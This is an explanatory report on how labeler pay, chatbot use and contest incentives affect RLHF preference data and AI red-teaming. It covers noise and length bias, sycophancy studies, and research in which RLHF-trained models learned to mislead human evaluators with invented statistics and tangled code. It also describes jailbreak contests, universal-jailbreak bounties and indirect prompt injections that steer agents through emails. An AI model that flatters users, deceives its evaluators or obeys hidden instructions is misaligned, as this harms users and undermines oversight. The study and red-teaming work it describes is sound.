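All these estimates come from research tasks. People who label for AI developers may earn more and face closer supervision, but they also have to write a lot, often to a deadline. At least one large project had a serious problem with spam. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors flooded Scale AI's Bulba Experts program with it over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The program was supposed to hire experts to help train Google's AI. The documents describe the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". In many cases, the people who sent it still got paid.

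These documents are good evidence that labelers use the same shortcuts on real AI projects, even projects meant for experts. They don't show what share of the work was spam, or how much of the spam Scale AI removed before Google could use it.

Futurism reports that many workers have accused Scale AI of wage theft, and that critics have called the working conditions "digital sweatshops". US data workers report low pay and short time targets, so some may use a chatbot because they can't finish on time without one. If so, banning the chatbot without changing the target will probably lead to more careless clicking or fewer workers.

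### Are machine-made labels worse?

A chatbot's labels can be better than those a hurried person would have produced. In the summary experiments, texts that the program attributed to a chatbot kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for human texts. Earlier work had found that this measure closely tracks people's ratings of quality. A chatbot might also know more about landlord law than the labeler, so a developer who wants correct answers to factual questions may benefit when labelers ask a chatbot.

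But chatbot answers are also more alike. The summaries attributed to chatbots scored 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27% for the human ones. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. On a more practical question, about 30% of the other participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of suspected chatbot users, a difference that would have misled a developer trying to learn what people want.

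Labels that come from the same chatbot are also much less useful as a check on one another. If five people judge a pair separately and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead copy the answer of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each label is more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. The developer will see five people agree on everything. If it believes they worked separately and were each right 90% of the time, it will expect the majority to be wrong less than 1% of the time instead of 10%.

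Developers can also openly replace labelers with AI. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares two answers, usually by following written principles, and the developer trains another model on those choices. This is cheaper and faster than hiring people. It also has an advantage over labelers secretly using chatbots, because the developer knows which model made each choice and can measure its mistakes.

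Using several models doesn't fully restore independence. In the New York experiment, Llama's labels had an agreement score of 0.62 with GPT-4's, while neither model scored above 0.47 against people working alone. Models also use templates. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a program trained on SNLI's human-written sentences to guess a sentence's category without seeing the caption. It was right 72% of the time on other human sentences and 88% on sentences by GPT-4, so replacing the workers with GPT-4 would have made their formulas more common.

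AI feedback is therefore most useful when someone can check it against careful human judgments. The check only works if the people making those judgments don't use a chatbot. In the deposit example, the model giving feedback might treat the invented law as real. If the people checking it ask a similar chatbot, they will probably approve the same wrong answer, and the developer will take their agreement as proof that its AI feedback works.

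## What do careless labels do to the model trained on them?

The direction of wrong labels matters more than their number. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across a large dataset, but if many labelers simply pick the longer answer, the model learns to write long answers.

### Random errors and shared bias

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that careful labelers would choose answer A 90% of the time and that the other labels are coin tosses. If p is the share of careful labelers who choose A, and e is the share of labels that are coin tosses, A's share of all the votes is

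(1 − e) × p + e / 2

If 30% of the labels are coin tosses, A's share comes to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15, or 78%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.20 to 1.27. A is still ahead, because coin tosses can't push its share below 50%. The developer can make up for the loss by collecting more labels. If careful labelers split 60 to 40 on a pair, the majority of 65 careful labels will be right about 95% of the time. With 30% coin tosses, it takes about 135 labels to reach the same reliability.

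Now suppose that the other 30% of labels come from people who always pick the longer answer, and that careful labelers prefer the shorter one 60% of the time. Only careful labelers vote for the shorter answer, so its share falls to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the worse answer wins. Buying more labels only makes the developer more certain of the mistake. The longer answer wins more than 90% of the time with 100 labels, and almost always with 1,000. The shorter answer would win only if more than 71% of careful labelers preferred it.

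Training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of training with unlimited data. For two kinds of answer with fixed rewards, it works like this:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap)

Here β stands for how hard training pushes the chatbot toward high rewards. Suppose β is 5 and the chatbot starts out writing short and long answers equally often.

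| Labels | Votes for the short answer | Reward gap in its favor | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 30% coin tosses | 57% | 0.28 | 80% |
| 30% always pick the longer answer | 42% | −0.32 | 17% |

Real datasets rarely contain many votes on the same pair, so the reward model has to learn from patterns across thousands of different pairs. If careless raters choose by length, the model can easily pick up that pattern, whereas random choices give it no pattern to learn.

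### Spoiling labels on purpose

Several teams have tested the effect of random errors by adding them to real data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and to continue helpful conversations. They treated a larger model's preferences as correct and reversed some of them before training. They then checked how often the larger model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

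When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could cost 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels reversed, and did harm at 50%, where the labels contain no information at all. (Reversing a label is worse than tossing a coin, which is right half the time. Reversing 30% of labels does as much damage as replacing 60% with coin tosses.)

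Gao and colleagues also tried concentrating the errors in close calls, and adding random errors to the larger model's scores. The harm was similar, and they concluded that the amount of noise matters rather than its type. But they didn't test errors that systematically favor one kind of answer, which are more dangerous.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The loss is larger than these figures suggest, because if a reward model agrees with labelers 70% of the time at its best, even tossing a coin would keep 71% of that accuracy. The reward models also became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving toward 50%, as the formula for random errors predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder test, in which making 25% of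 labels random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%.

It is hard to know how much noise real datasets contain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag labels that were probably wrong. It flagged about 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, a human-labeled dataset, and 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. If the second figure is roughly right, HH-RLHF is close to the level of noise at which Gao and colleagues found that extra errors do a lot of harm. But some of the flagged labels may reflect honest minority views.

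### Longer and more confident answers

Evidence suggests that people reward the wrong features in answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer but worse answers. The paper also cites evidence that people approve wrong answers that sound assertive.

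Newer reward models have a different problem with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers to school math problems, one right and one wrong, with average lengths between 170 and 185 words. They then padded the right answers to an average of 477 words and tested the models again. An older reward model did no better than chance on the original pairs, but usually picked the right answer once it was longer. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the right one was longer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

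All five reward models also penalized answers for expressing doubt. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored wrong answers higher when stated flatly than when given with a similar warning. In the deposit example, a reward model like these would probably penalize answer A for adding that the rules depend on where the tenant lives.

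Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, or hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed it. This didn't work well for flattery, which doesn't correspond to such a simple direction.

Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a penalty for every word fragment it wrote. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong. Training it without the penalty had changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than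 been replaced by another. To check for this, a developer has to measure several biases at once in what the newly trained chatbot writes.

### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own beliefs. A statistical model predicted the labelers' choices from these features with 71% accuracy. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though labelers also favored truthful answers.

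Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a message from a user who believed it, a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was tough because the workers couldn't look anything up and each flattering reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

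Later work found that the same reward model can make a chatbot more flattering on some questions and more honest on others. Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and wrote 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others.

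Agreement isn't always a fault, since some users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, took this into account when they examined three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The more agreeable answer won in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare chatbots), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has labelers from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

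The datasets differed most when users were wrong. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment disfavored it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because someone choosing a favorite chatbot may judge differently from someone asked to think about values.

Much of the flattery also seems to come from earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three tests of sycophancy after every stage. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage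 points.

These results make it hard to blame preference comparisons for most of the flattery in such models, though large commercial chatbots may differ. Labelers may still be partly responsible, because they also write some of the example answers that models imitate. The results also don't contradict Shapira and colleagues, because average flattery can stay flat when it rises on some questions and falls on others. Some flattery has nothing to do with labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

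### Evaluators who were paid to be right

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to fool people who are trying hard. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who could program to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A student could earn $9 for being certain and right, and $1 for being certain and wrong.

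After the models were trained, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work, although it was barely more correct. The evaluators also became much more likely to approve wrong answers.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Judgments by people with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
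| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' effort did not fall after training. Readers used their full three minutes before and after, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained models' output had become harder to check. The question-answering model invented statistics that sounded convincing and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a student was likely to try. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 27% of the official ones.

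When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. So the problem was the reward, not this kind of training. Both models were small and are now outdated, but the bias against doubt that Fein and colleagues found in 2026 would still reward a chatbot for sounding more certain than it should.

### How much of this comes from pay?

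Pay can't explain the results in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where people worked hard and earned more for being right. It also can't easily explain the second row of the table, where the reward came from people who had been told to do their best and take as long as they liked, and the model still learned to mislead. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had a similar problem, because even a conscientious person can't recognize a well-written falsehood without a way to check it.

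Shapira and colleagues suggest another honest cause. A labeler who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that agrees with it. They expect this to happen more often when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, as on some feedback platforms, but they haven't tested it.

Pay may still make these human limits matter more. Three minutes is too short to check an argument about a long passage, and labelers paid by volume have a reason to set themselves a similar limit. People in a hurry have little to judge by except length, confidence and tone, so they make more mistakes, and the mistakes are similar.

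*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions could have this effect more generally. If hundreds of labelers are under the same strain, their judgments may shift in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shift. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data.

A direct test would pay two groups of labelers differently, train a model on each group's labels and compare the models. Such studies are very hard to find. The bonus experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* comes closest, but each person labeled only nine pairs. That gave about 800 labels, far too few to show how the bonus would affect a chatbot. Separate experiments support the claims that pay affects labels and that labels affect models, but nobody can yet say what share of a chatbot's wordiness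 or flattery comes from how its labelers were paid.

### What filtering can recover

Developers don't have to train on every label they buy. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training the same model on each cleaned dataset. One of the best methods used six public reward models and either removed or reversed any label that more than half of them disagreed with. Another reward model then scored the trained model's answers.

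| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect labels helped on all four datasets, while reversing them did harm on three. Reversing is riskier because it turns a good label flagged by mistake into a wrong one, whereas removing it only wastes it. The earlier *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing the most doubtful labels improved a reward model, so the better choice probably depends on how accurately the developer can identify errors.

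The kind of error also matters. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This consistently helped when most of the errors were in close calls, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when errors were equally likely everywhere, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. The researchers judged which pairs were clear with the same model that defined the correct labels, an advantage no developer has.

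Pan and colleagues avoid using such a model by comparing each label with those on similar texts. Their training method leaves out a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst, and they report that it beats earlier methods on several benchmarks. It should work well against scattered mistakes, which stand out from the labels around them.

Shared bias doesn't stand out in this way. In the length example, 58% of the votes go to the longer answer, so a filter that keeps only the majority's votes will remove those for the shorter one, all of which came from careful people. Outside judges help only if they don't have the same bias. A committee of reward models like the five that Fein and colleagues tested would tend to reject labels that favor a properly cautious answer.

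If the developer knows which feature is distorting the labels, it can measure the distortion with ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. Careful labelers will split evenly on pairs that differ in length but not in quality, so if 30% of labels always favor the longer answer, that answer will get 65% of the votes. The developer can double the extra 15 points to recover the 30%, then correct the 42% in the earlier example to 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. It can also train the reward model directly on ties, so that the model learns not to reward length alone. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the most useful ties when the developer can't train on all of them. Both uses still require someone to judge carefully that the two answers are equally good.

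Another approach is to model each labeler separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that represented each labeler's views separately did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes. Tracking each labeler's answers can also help find careless work. If 30 out of 100 labelers always pick the longer answer, they will be easy to find after a few dozen pairs each, and removing them restores the true 60%.

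If instead all 100 labelers are in a hurry and take the shortcut on 30% of their pairs, the totals will be the same, but the labelers will all look alike. The developer then can't pick out careless labelers to remove or a careful group to use for comparison, so it needs judgments from someone who had time to read both answers.

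## What happens when red-teamers are paid for successful or new attacks?

A developer can check a red-teamer's attack by rerunning it, but a working attack only proves that the model can fail in that way. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it fails, how much harm the failures could do and how many different ways there are to cause them. Yet prizes usually go to whoever produces a successful attack, or to the first person who reports one.

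### A hundred successes, three weaknesses

Suppose a developer pays $100 for each successful attack and receives 100 of them. Its engineers then work out that all 100 exploit the same three weaknesses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Weakness | Paid successes | Attempts | Success rate | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops its rules when it plays a fictional character | 84 | 4,200 | 2% | Rude jokes |
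| The model loses track of its rules in long conversations | 13 | 650 | 2% | Bad medical advice |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in a file | 3 | 6 | 50% | Stolen passwords |

The developer has spent $8,400 on the first weakness and $300 on the third, though the third is the most reliable and the most dangerous. Few people tried the third, perhaps because it took longer to set up and paid no better.

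A developer that pays only for successes often has no record of the attempts. Without one, it can't calculate a failure rate, since 100 successes could come from 200 attempts (50%) or 200,000 (0.05%). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. A contest twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many successes against the same models. Even a properly calculated rate measures how often the model fails when people are trying to break it, not how often it fails with ordinary users.

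### Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that hired 324 US workers to make chatbots say harmful things and paid them no extra for succeeding. The 307 workers from Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the 17 from the freelance site Upwork earned $20 an hour. At each turn, the workers also chose the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic used some of these choices to train a reward model.

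The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, or more than 600 each on average. Some used templates, such as asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. By changing the letter and the group, a worker could produce many attacks without thinking about whether they were useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, which rewarded finishing more tasks in less time. They had no comparison group on different pay, so they couldn't measure how much of the repetition the pay caused.

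Paying for success would have been difficult because people disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. The workers rated their own attacks and reported success about 35% of the time. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the attacker was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose only to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no and left out the attacker's own.

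The large dataset also had gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset.

### What public contests pay for

Public contests do pay for successful attacks. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, invited people to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the prize money as follows.

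| Prize | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest numbers of successful attacks | $86,000 |
| Shares of a pool, equal for every success | $45,000 |
| First person to make a model fail on every target in a round | $25,800 |
| Most examples of a model refusing a harmless request | $10,000 |
| First success by a newcomer | $5,000 |

About three quarters of the money therefore depended on how many successes people had. The organizers counted only one success per person for each combination of model and target, so nobody could earn more by repeating an attack there. But a participant could earn more by reusing an attack on another model or adapting it to another target. The rule for harmless requests was stricter because each example had to be meaningfully different from the person's others, whichever model it came from.

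*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the contest, found that most attacks were closely tailored to one model and target, but a significant number worked on others with minimal changes. One template, in which an attacker only had to replace the harmful request, worked on 58% of the targets for one Google model.

According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, and 161 participants won money. The top five had 924 successes each, so the organizers ranked them by speed. Their equal totals don't show how many different weaknesses each had found.

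The organizers did record failed attempts, but the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dividing successes by individual attempts gives 3.4%, while the paper reports that 12.7% of user sessions succeeded. Individual attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time against the strongest model and 6.5% against the weakest, yet a success against either earned the same share of the pool. The prizes for being first gave people some reason to work on the stronger models too.

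Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan contest with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so most of the data reflected a few people's habits, as it had at Anthropic.

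One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. The researchers found four other groups of similar attacks, three of which also came from one person each. The five groups contained only 117 attacks in total, so most successes weren't copies of this kind. But the researchers looked for similar wording that worked in at least three scenarios, so they could have missed people using the same idea in different words. They had also removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but a participant could get around this by changing a single character. They acknowledged that some people might have used one strategy repeatedly, but saw no clear way to correct for it and left the data as it was.

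An attack may also succeed partly by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. A contest that pays after one success will therefore pay for some attacks that rarely work.

Other contests reward different qualities, which can distort the work in different ways:

- *Brevity.* *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, in order to encourage innovation. Anyone could take over the prize with a shorter one. This gives people a reason to trim a working attack instead of looking for a different weakness.
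- *Speed.* A participant who wrote about another contest in *Gray Swan AI* recalled everyone racing to break as many models as possible because each first success earned a prize.
- *Interest.* For a small contest linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed the judges, and told participants, "The more interesting your attack, the better." This is a pure novelty reward, though a small one.

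### Bounties for a single serious failure

AI developers also offer bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole list of dangerous questions. The finder can't divide such a method into dozens of small successes, and it would be far more useful to a real attacker than a trick that works once.

Anthropic first offered invited testers a reward for getting past a prototype of its filters against questions about weapons. An attack succeeded only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail. According to VentureBeat, about 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours competing for the $15,000 reward, and nobody succeeded.

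Anthropic then held a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass eight levels with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with several jailbreaks. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats in about a week. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one found a universal jailbreak. For a later test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks.

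OpenAI has since raised its prize for finding biological dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all ten of its test questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

The failed attempts in Anthropic's first bounty were informative because the hours spent on them were counted. Under the statistical "rule of three", if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/n. If each hour counts as a trial, 3,000 hours without a success suggest that these testers would find a universal jailbreak less than once per 1,000 hours. But this limit applies only to people with similar skills and ideas. A larger group soon succeeded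 in the public challenge, although the version they attacked may have been easier to beat than the prototype.

The best argument for bounties is that a public prize can attract someone with an approach a salaried team never considered. A salaried team has a limited number of people, who often share the same training and assumptions. Gray Swan argues that large public tests often reveal things that internal testing misses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, adds that attackers keep adapting, so a fixed set of known attacks soon becomes a poor test. Both organizations help run or analyze such contests and have an interest in them, but Anthropic's experience supports their claims.

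Bounties are also cheap for developers, because testers aren't paid for failed attempts. If somebody had won the $15,000, the testers would have earned an average of $5 an hour. Nobody did, so they earned nothing from the bounty. People who need a reliable income can't do much work on these terms. An all-or-nothing prize also discourages testers from reporting partial findings. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for these at its discretion, so a tester who gets four of five answers can't know whether it is worth writing them up.

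### Questions that models get wrong

Rewarding people for making a model fail can also fill a dataset with mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge organized at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered prizes for difficult questions and drew on a very large group of outside contributors. The organizers kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly. According to Scale AI, human experts reviewed 13,000 questions, and 3,000 made it into the first public version.

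A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and only the questions a model fails are kept. If the model answers half of the 950 sound questions correctly, it will fail the other 475 and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions will rise from 5% to about 10%. If a better model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, it will fail only 95 of them, and about 34% of the questions kept will be faulty. Human reviewers therefore have to be more careful as models improve.

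The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that in 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, used human experts and AI to check the test's chemistry and biology questions, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

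The test's makers then checked it themselves and found an error rate of about 18%. They noted that on a health-related set of questions, the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as wrong. So the two estimates differ partly because the reviewers used different standards, and some of these questions may not have a settled answer. Even 18% is a lot for a test that ranks the best models, since a model can lose points for a correct answer. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions in response to its own findings.

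Attack contests can have the same problem when software decides who gets paid. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the automatic judge accepts all of them plus 1% of the failures. About 10 of the 40 paid attacks will then be failures. Participants in the 2025 contest got instant verdicts, so they could learn what the judge accepted. They could appeal to human experts when it rejected an attack, but had no reason to appeal when it wrongly accepted one. The researchers later used a stricter automatic judge to select attacks for a permanent test.

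### When a report costs almost nothing

Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws. This system relies on reports taking some work to write, but chatbots have made them easy to write.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the program had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. The average of more than $1,100 per flaw is cheap for such widely used software. He also announced that the program would close on January 31, 2026, to reduce what he called "terror reporting."

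TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that the rewards had tempted people to invent flaws, and that the resulting reports led to overload and abuse. The project still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays for them. Stenberg told The Stack that bounties had been good for free software, but the flood of poor reports was putting the system at risk.

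This doesn't prove that the money alone caused the flood of reports, because chatbots had made reports easier to write over the same period. The two probably combined to cause it. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and someone has a chatbot write reports that each have a 0.5% chance of being accepted. Each report takes a minute to produce and is worth an average of $5 to the sender. If a volunteer needs half an hour to check one, volunteers spend an average of 100 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find.

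One possible remedy is an entry deposit, which the project keeps if the report turns out to be worthless. The sender's expected gain is then

p × B − (1 − p) × D − c

Here p is the chance that the report is valid, B is the bounty, D is the deposit and c is the cost of writing the report. With a $10 deposit, the person sending chatbot reports loses about $5 on each one, while a skilled researcher whose reports are valid half the time still expects to gain $495 before the cost of the work. Even a small deposit could discourage mass submissions without greatly affecting skilled researchers.

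A deposit could also keep out students and people in poorer countries. Researchers would have to trust the organization not to keep deposits for honest mistakes, even though it would profit from rejecting reports. The organization could avoid this conflict by giving lost deposits to charity, or by refunding the deposit for any report that shows real work.

Gray Swan instead required participants in the 2025 contest to write every attack by hand. It could at least watch for suspicious activity on its own platform. The curl volunteers received finished reports, so they had much less evidence to judge by.

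### Does it help to train on attacks that worked?

Developers also use successful attacks as training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether this helps by having Mechanical Turk workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned workers to try to fool a language model called BERT, try to fool another called ELECTRA, or write questions without seeing a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and workers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it answered wrongly, so they could double their pay.

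The researchers had other workers check about 20% of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked questions were faulty. They then trained models on equal numbers of each kind of question. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, a third model, answered with exactly the expected words.

| Training questions | Score on questions that had fooled BERT | Score on ordinary questions |
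|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Random questions from people trying to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| Questions from people who saw no model | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training RoBERTa only on successful questions made it better at similar questions but worse at ordinary ones. Training it on a random sample of the same group's questions, including failures, gave almost as much improvement and did less harm. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT and ELECTRA, the random sample led to higher average scores than the successful questions did, even on questions that had fooled BERT, though these results varied between training runs. The questions that failed to fool the model were therefore worth keeping, even though they had earned no bonus.

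On 12 other question sets, models trained on the ordinary questions usually did better than those trained on questions meant to fool a model. Kaushik and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Bartolo and colleagues, which found that training on questions meant to fool a model improved performance on similarly difficult questions, but that the results depended on which models the researchers used to collect the questions and which they trained on them. In other research Kaushik and colleagues cite, models became harder to fool after several rounds of this training, and mixing the difficult questions with the original data also improved performance on the original test.

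The same people were offered the bonus and told to fool a model, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The models are also far weaker than today's chatbots. But a chatbot trained mostly on successful attacks could plausibly get worse at ordinary requests in a similar way, for example by refusing harmless questions that resemble an attack. The 2025 contest offered $10,000 for examples of unnecessary refusals, which was a sensible way to look for this problem.

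### Paying for more than a success

Developers could pay more for serious findings than for minor ones. OpenAI did something like this in a $500,000 contest in August 2025. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest as a search for "novel" flaws in two of the company's models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that expert judges also considered how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether others could reproduce the finding. According to an event listing for the *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team could submit at most five distinct issues, which gave teams a reason to choose their best findings rather than split one into many.

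The drawback is that judging the attacks takes a lot of time. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a German research center whose team placed in the contest, mentions more than 600 ranked entries. If 600 teams each submitted five findings and judges spent an hour on each finding, judging would take 3,000 hours. Judging severity also takes expertise. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could tell whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work.

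Removing duplicates would stop developers from paying for the same weakness many times. Comparing the wording of prompts isn't enough to find duplicates, because similar prompts may exploit different weaknesses and very different prompts may exploit the same one. A better test is to fix the weakness behind one attack and rerun the rest. If 84 attacks stop working, the developer can treat them as one finding and divide a single, larger reward among the people who reported it. This would take longer than comparing wording, and the groups won't always be clear because retraining a model can change its behavior in several ways at once.

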